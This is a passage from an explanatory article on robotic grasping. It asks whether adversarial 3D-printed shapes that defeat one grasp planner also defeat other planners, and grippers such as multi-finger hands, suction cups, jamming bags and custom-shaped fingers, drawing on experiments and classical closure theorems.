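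Because both planners did worse on the same set, they may share a weakness. AnyGrasp learned from real camera images and Dex-Net from synthetic ones, but both used labels calculated from contact physics rather than real grasps. AnyGrasp's labels use the antipodal condition, and Dex-Net's use a calculation of how well a grasp resists forces and torques. If both calculations overrate grasps on a certain kind of surface, both networks will learn the error. AnyGrasp does correct for one weakness in Dex-Net's labels by lowering the score of grasps far from the object's estimated centre of mass. With this correction, a long, heavy object slipped in the gripper in 11 of 25 attempts, compared with 16 of 25 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

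There is stronger evidence that planners overlook good grasps on ordinary objects. *GraRe* (2026) describes a method that changes only the order in which the robot tries an existing planner's candidate grasps. With three planners that can approach from any direction, on the same arm and gripper, this raised success in cluttered scenes from 68–73% to 87–91%. It eliminated more than half of the failures without retraining the planners. The tests used household and similar objects, so they don't show whether ranking also causes most failures on adversarial shapes.

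### What would count as transfer?

An adversarial shape transfers if a search finds it by attacking one planner and it then makes a different planner fail too. Call the attacked planner A and the other one B. With the same gripper for both, a simple measure is

T = (drop in B's success rate) / (drop in A's success rate)

where each drop is the difference between the original object and the altered one. T is near 0 if the shape affects only planner A and near 1 if it affects both equally.

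A high T isn't enough, because a shape that no planner could grasp would also give one. The test therefore needs a third measurement, the success rate of the best grasp that a wide search can find. These made-up values show the possible results:

| | Planner A | Planner B | Best grasp found | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakness of planner A only** | 80% → 20% | 85% → 80% | 95% → 95% | 0.08 |
| **Weakness that both planners share** | 80% → 20% | 85% → 30% | 95% → 95% | 0.92 |
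| **Shape that is hard to grasp** | 80% → 20% | 85% → 30% | 95% → 35% | 0.92 |

To show that false positives transfer, planner B would also have to give a high score to the grasp that fails. Planner A's success rate on the altered shape must be measured in new trials after the search. Otherwise, bad luck during the search will make A's drop in success look too large and T too small.

The choice of planner B also matters. Pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved to fool one image classifier fooled a second classifier much more often if the two had the same design. For grasping, a planner trained on human labels or simulated lifts would be a better choice than one trained on the same physics-based labels as planner A.

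The searches described so far don't provide this measurement. Several planners have been tested on EGAD's objects, but those objects weren't evolved to defeat any planner. Goel and colleagues attacked Contact-GraspNet but didn't test their CrashShapes on another planner. *AdvGrasp* comes closer, because PointNetGPD approved many of the spoiled grasps, but PointNetGPD had no chance to pick better ones, as a second planner would have.

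The experiment would take fairly little work. With three planners on one arm, each making 20 attempts at each of 20 CrashShapes and their 20 originals, it would require 2,400 grasps, about two and a half times as many as either EGAD test.

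## Are the shapes hard for every gripper?

A second planner using the same gripper may find a good grasp that the first one missed, but it can't show whether the shape would also be hard for a softer hand, a suction cup or a hand with more fingers. Mathematicians have proved that large families of shapes have a grasp, so part of the answer needs no experiment.

### The longest line through an object

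Hong, Lafferriere and colleagues (1990), in *Fine Manipulation with Multifinger Hands*, proved that every smooth closed body has a pair of points where two fingers can push straight towards each other. The proof picks the two surface points P₁ and P₂ that are farthest apart, which means maximising

f(P₁, P₂) = ‖P₁ − P₂‖²

The line between the two points on the surface that are farthest apart meets the surface at right angles at both ends. If it met the surface at a slant, sliding one point slightly along the surface would make the line longer, but it is already the longest. The line therefore runs down the middle of both friction cones, so any friction coefficient above zero is enough, even if the body has hollows.

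Two point fingers still can't stop the body from spinning about the line between them, but Hong and colleagues showed that three well-placed fingers can. Soft fingertips also work, and Teichmann notes in *Grasping and Fixturing* (1995) that two of them are enough on a smooth object.

The proof fails on objects with corners, because a corner has no normal and the longest line through a shape such as a cube runs from corner to corner. Bose, Bremner and Toussaint (1996) proved in *All convex polyhedra can be clamped with parallel jaw grippers* that parallel jaws can clamp every convex polyhedron (a flat-faced solid) regardless of the gripper's size, and that for every other polyhedron, some size of gripper works. Wang and colleagues' cube with 10-degree pyramids is still convex, so this result covers it.

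Flat jaws can use edges and corners that a pointed finger would slide off. For example, two flat plates can squeeze a regular tetrahedron across a pair of opposite edges. This is its narrowest width, about 0.71 times the length of an edge, so the tetrahedron can't turn without pushing the plates apart. A pointed finger pushing in the same direction on the face beside the edge would push at 54.7 degrees to the face's normal and slip unless the friction coefficient μ was above 1.41.

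### Why a robot may not be able to use the grasp

The ends of the longest line through an object are usually poor places to grip. For example, a gripper that opens 50 mm can't reach both ends of an ellipsoid 80 mm long and 30 mm thick. If the ellipsoid stands upright, the table also blocks its lower end.

A wider gripper could reach the ends of a body lying on its side, but at μ = 0.5 its closing line could miss their centre by only 2.8 mm before the fingers slipped. If the fingers close across the middle instead, they can be 32 mm off along the body's length, or 6.7 mm off in height. Lower friction reduces these margins, to about 0.6 mm at the ends when μ = 0.1. The amount of friction therefore affects whether a robot can carry out a grasp, but not whether one exists.

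Real objects add obstacles that the proofs leave out. A finger can be too thick to reach a point at the bottom of a narrow slot, and the palm or the other finger may hit a part that sticks out.

### How many fingers are enough?

With more fingers, a hand can hold more shapes with less friction. Teichmann's thesis collects the classical results, which assume point fingers that can go anywhere on the surface:

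| | Flat shapes | Solid objects |
|---|---|---|
| **No friction, piecewise smooth surface** | 6, except for discs | 12, except for surfaces of revolution |
| **No friction, straight sides or flat faces** | 4 | 7 |
| **With friction** | 3 | 4 |

These numbers of fingers are enough to resist a force and torque in any direction. Without friction, each finger applies one wrench, and the wrenches must surround the origin, as in the Ferrari-Canny calculation. Surrounding a point takes at least one more vector than there are dimensions. Wrenches on a flat shape have three components, so it needs at least four fingers, while those on a solid object have six, so it needs at least seven.

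Mishra, Schwartz and Sharir derived the upper limits of 6 and 12 fingers in 1987. They imagined a finger on every point of the surface and showed that the resulting wrenches together surround the origin. Steinitz's theorem then let them discard all but two fingers per dimension of wrench space. The limits don't apply to shapes such as a smooth bottle with a perfectly round cross-section. Every surface normal passes through the bottle's central axis, so no frictionless push can stop it from spinning.

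In 1990, Markenscoff, Ni and Papadimitriou reduced the number from 12 to 7 for a large group of solid objects without rotational symmetry. Their result holds if the largest sphere that fits inside the object touches the surface at isolated points whose normals can be combined, with positive weights, to give any direction. It covers polyhedra. They also proved the numbers for grasps with friction.

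Extra fingers can make up for low friction, as on a regular tetrahedron. Two point fingers on its faces need a friction coefficient of at least 0.71. Three fingers, one on each sloping face, need just over 0.35. Four fingers, one on each face, can hold it with any nonzero friction.

A 3D mesh is a polyhedron, so four frictional fingers could in principle hold every shape in EGAD and every adversarial print. No search could find a solid shape that a hand with enough freely placed fingers couldn't hold. But the proofs allow fingers underneath the object, where the table usually blocks them.

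Direct tests of such hands on adversarial prints are scarce. Simulated multi-finger hands could turn EGAD objects reliably, which suggests that those shapes offer plenty of contacts. In the *AdvGrasp* simulations, however, reshaping an object removed the advantage of three-finger grasps in lifting, though the fingers could not move to new positions.

### Thimbles, pinches and whole hands

Ackerman reports that the Berkeley researchers put on thimbles, pinched the altered objects between two fingers and found them hard to pick up. The thimbles covered the soft, grippy skin of their fingertips and removed much of their sense of touch, so the test resembled the robot's attempts with point-contact fingers. His article gives no success rate and no comparison with bare fingers.

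A reporter had similar trouble without thimbles. Captain's *Why It's So Hard For Robots To Get A Grip* describes a lumpy red print about the size of a large baked potato, one of the shapes Goldberg calls adversarial. When Captain closed his thumb and forefinger on the part that looked most like a handle, the print slipped out at once. On a later visit, he watched a YuMi robot reach for it the same way and drop it too. The robot then tried another spot and got a good grip.

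That second attempt succeeded with the same object and the same gripper, so the shape had at least one workable two-finger grasp. The reporter and the robot had both started with a bad one.

Robitzki writes that most people find the altered cubes and similar objects easy to grab, and credits the opposable thumb. His article doesn't describe a test, but the claim is plausible. People ordinarily grip an object with several fingers and perhaps the palm, with soft skin at every contact. This usually makes more contacts than the four frictional ones in the table, and some fingers can reach underneath.

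A whole hand isn't always necessary either. The volunteers in the AnyGrasp experiments picked up Dex-Net and EGAD prints with a two-finger jaw about as reliably as everyday objects. They didn't try the altered cubes, so the two tests don't contradict each other, but an obvious possible reason for the difference is that the jaw had rubber tips while the thimbles were hard.

### Softer fingertips

The Berkeley group had already looked for better fingertips. According to the project page *Optimizing Surfaces for Grasping*, they moulded silicone surfaces with different textures and tested 32 gripper designs on a robot that reset the object automatically after each attempt. The tests took 1,377 grasps and more than 30 hours. The best design then succeeded in 94% of 80 attempts, ten on each of eight 3D-printed objects. The page describes this design as the lab's primary gripper.

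With 80 attempts, the true success rate is probably between 86% and 98%. The eight objects may well be the ones Mahler and colleagues used to test Dex-Net 2.0, since both studies used eight printed objects and a YuMi. If so, the high success rates on those objects depend partly on silicone tips the group had developed for awkward shapes. Silicone tips also helped with EGAD's bumpy E5 and D6.

Softer tips should help even more on the altered cube. At μ = 0.2, a square grip on a 10-degree slope allows an error of 1.3 degrees. At μ = 1, it allows 35 degrees, and on a 30-degree slope it still allows 15 degrees.

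Repeating the Berkeley test of the altered cubes and cuboctahedra with silicone tips would be easy and very informative. If the success rate rose from 13% to 90%, the cubes would be hard only for slippery, pointed fingers. If it stayed near 13%, low friction couldn't be the main cause of the drops.

### Suction needs a different kind of surface

A suction cup touches an object in only one place, so the object doesn't need opposing faces, but the cup does need an airtight seal. In *Dex-Net 3.0*, Mahler and colleagues model the rim of the cup as a ring of springs. They count a seal as possible if the whole ring can lie on the surface, the surface has no holes inside the ring, and no spring has to bend or stretch too far. The cup must then be able to hold the object against gravity.

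They used a cup 15 mm across, and picked five prints with curved or narrow surfaces that offer it few places to seal. The table shows how often three ways of choosing a target worked:

| | 25 simple solids | 25 common objects | Five adversarial prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network trained on the full dataset** | 98% | 82% | 58% |
| **Network trained on the five prints only** | 77% | 67% | 81% |
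| **Flat patch near the object's centre, no learning** | 94% | 86% | 62% |

Training on the five prints alone raised success on them from 58% to 81% with the same cup and camera, so at least 23 percentage points of the failures came from the first network's choices rather than the shapes. The first network had also trained on the five prints, but along with a large collection of other models. It did no better on the adversarial prints than the simple rule about flat patches.

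The robot most often failed by trying to seal the cup on a surface where no seal was possible. Mahler and colleagues attribute this partly to the depth camera's limited resolution, because their model can identify such surfaces when given the exact shape. This helps explain why the robot did so much better on the same prints when it had their shapes and positions.

The altered cube should be easy for the same cup because three of its faces are still flat. If the cube is 40 mm wide, each side of a 10-degree pyramid has room for a circle 16.8 mm across, so the cup would fit there too. A solid plastic cube of that size weighs less than 100 g, well below the limit of about 0.9 kg that the vacuum system in the Dex-Net tests could lift. Ackerman mentions that the Berkeley researchers planned to try suction and other grippers on their shapes.

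Other objects are easy to grip with fingers but can't be picked up with suction. In *'Ambidextrous' Robots Could Dramatically Speed E-Commerce*, a news item from the Association of American Universities (AAU), Mahler gives the example of clothing, because air leaks through the fabric. He adds that parallel jaws may not be able to reach both sides of some tools and toys. He concludes that no single gripper can handle every object.

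The group's response is Dex-Net 4.0, which, according to Graham, has a separate neural network for each of two arms, one with jaws and one with suction, and uses the networks to choose which arm picks up an object. A shape is then a problem only if it is hard for both grippers. If jaws lift an object 13% of the time and suction lifts it 95% of the time, a planner that chooses correctly will succeed 95% of the time.

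### Jamming grippers change the order of difficulty

Physics Today's *A universal robot gripper* (2010) describes an early jamming gripper, which has a latex bag full of ground coffee instead of fingers. The robot pushes the bag onto an object, and the loose grounds flow around it. A pump then sucks out the air, which packs the grounds together and makes the bag rigid.

*HybGrip* lists three effects that keep the object in place: friction against the membrane, suction where the membrane makes an airtight seal, and interlocking where the hardened grains reach around part of the object. *Universal Robotic Gripper based on the Jamming of Granular Material* (2010) relates the holding force to the object's size, roughness and surface angle. None of these effects requires two opposing faces, but a shape the bag cannot close around will be hard to hold.

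Researchers usually test these grippers on simple shapes, not on the Dex-Net or EGAD prints. Even so, the results show how much the order of difficulty can change:

| Gripper | Held well | Held badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Bag pressed on from above** | Star | Coin |
| **Ring that closes around the object** | Cube (29.0 N) | Star (8.6 N) |
| **Bag with a support rod, on a flexible arm** | Sphere (10 of 10 lifts) | Triangular pyramid (1 of 10 lifts) |

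The first row comes from *A Comprehensive Dataset of Grains for Granular Jamming in Soft Robotics* (2022), which attributes the strong grip on the star to the star's many overhangs. The ring gripper comes from *The Jamming Donut* (2022), and its membrane struggled to expand into the narrow gaps between the star's points. A feature that helps one jamming gripper can therefore weaken another. Changing only the membrane also affects grip. In *Getting a Grip* (2021), an evolved membrane held a ball, a cube and a coin far better than a standard bag did, but a star only slightly better.

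In *Shape, Size, and Fabrication Effects in 3D Printed Granular Jamming Grippers* (2021), even the hardest object, the coin, had a mean holding force of 0.967 N. That is the weight of about 100 g, many times that of an ordinary coin. The coin was "hardest" mostly in the sense that it was the easiest to pull out, although the 2022 dataset also includes some grips on the coin that failed outright.

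The pyramid is a more serious case, because the robot had to lift it. *A Support-Enhanced Granular-Jamming Gripper for RL-based Grasping with Continuum Manipulators* (2026) attributes the nine failures to sharp edges, which made the membrane fold, and to the small area of stable contact. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 45%. But the gripper succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the cube and eight of ten with the cylinder, so the pyramid was clearly harder.

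Some limits of jamming grippers have little to do with how intricate a shape is. The object should be about half as wide as the bag, according to *Comparison of Different Technologies for Soft Robotics Grippers*, so a 10 cm print would need a bag about 20 cm across. *Granular jamming gripper with integrated suction* (2024) adds that the robot has to press the bag onto the object, which works badly if the object can move away, such as when it is floating.

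### Fingers made for one object

A factory that handles the same part all day can equip its robot with fingers shaped to fit that part. In *Fit2Form*, Ha, Agrawal and Song (2020) trained one network to design a pair of fingers for a given object and another to predict how well those fingers would hold it. In simulation, they compared the designs with a gripper's stock fingers and with "imprint" fingers, which are hollowed out to match the object's sides.

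| | Stock fingers | Imprint fingers | Fit2Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lifts the object** | 25.8% | 78.0% | 87.6% |
| **Keeps hold when pushed** | 2.4% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| **Lifts it after it has turned by 10 to 30 degrees** | 14.8% | 68.7% | 78.8% |

The stock fingers did so badly because the test was deliberately harsh. The gripper squeezed with 1 N, the objects weighed 50 g, and their friction coefficient was 0.2. The simulator, PyBullet, normally multiplies the coefficients of the two surfaces, and the fingers had a coefficient of 1, so the combined coefficient would be 0.2. If each finger presses with 1 N, friction can support at most 2 × 0.2 × 1 N = 0.4 N, while the object weighs 0.49 N. Flat fingers gripping vertical sides would therefore drop every object, even a perfect box.

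The designed fingers got around this by supporting the object from below. Some of them scoop it up from one or both sides, and others hook under a part that sticks out. This made friction much less important. When Ha and colleagues cut the objects' friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.05, success with the stock fingers fell from 25.8% to 2.0%, but with the designed fingers only from 88.9% to 73.0%. (The 88.9% is from a separate set of tests.)

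The test set included the 13 Dex-Net adversarial objects and more than 5,000 others, so the averages barely reflect results on the 13. But Ha and colleagues show successful strategies on several of them, including both examples of hooking. They also printed some of the designed fingers and matching objects, and saw the same strategies work on a real gripper that squeezed with 5 N.

*Automatic Fingerpad Customization* (2024) argues that close-fitting fingers tolerate small errors in position, because the object slides into the matching hollow. But Ha and colleagues found that imprint fingers often touched the object too early and closed around it crookedly. The Fit2Form designs left some extra room, which probably explains why they worked better on rotated objects.

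### Does "intrinsically hard" mean anything?

How hard a shape is to grasp depends on the gripper, the friction and the size. A star is easy for one jamming gripper and hard for another, and the tetrahedron needs twice as much friction with two fingers as with three. Wang and colleagues specified the gripper by defining their adversarial objects relative to a grasping policy for parallel jaws.

Size also affects how hard a shape is to grip, even with the same gripper and friction. An altered cube 60 mm wide doesn't fit between jaws that open 50 mm. One 10 mm wide fits easily, but an error of a few millimetres makes the fingers miss its faces. On a cube less than about 36 mm wide, a 15 mm suction cup doesn't fit on one side of a pyramid, so it has to use a flat face or seal across a ridge.

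Some shapes are still worse than others for many grippers at once. To be hard for all the common ones, an object would have to lack everything in the middle column:

| Gripper | What it needs | Example without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Two hard fingers** | Two reachable surfaces that are close enough to parallel and fit inside the opening | Tetrahedron gripped by its faces |
| **Suction cup** | An airtight patch as wide as the cup | Clothing |
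| **Jamming bag** | Something of the right size to close around | Coin |
| **Specially shaped fingers** | A part that they can reach under | Low cone standing on its base |

No number of fingers can lift the cone by its sides if they lean inwards from the vertical by more than arctan(μ). Every push the fingers can make without slipping then has a downward component, so squeezing the cone presses it onto the table. At μ = 0.5, this is true of any cone that is shorter than it is wide. The proofs about four and seven fingers still hold, but at least one of the fingers would have to be underneath the cone.

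A suction cup, or a jamming bag that seals against the surface, might still lift a solid plastic cone. Hundreds of 1 mm holes would prevent a seal by letting air in, and they are too small for a finger to hook into. The cone also has no overhang for the grains in a jamming bag to lock around. A perforated cone 60 mm wide and 30 mm high should therefore defeat jaws, suction cups, jamming bags and most custom fingers, as long as it stands on its base.

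The altered cube is much easier to grasp, since it has flat faces for suction and nearly parallel sides for rubber-tipped jaws. Even the cone is hard to grasp in only one position. If the robot slides it partly over the edge of the table, two fingers can pinch the rim, with one on the base and the other on the sloping side. These surfaces are 45 degrees away from parallel, so a tilted grip needs a friction coefficient of only 0.41.
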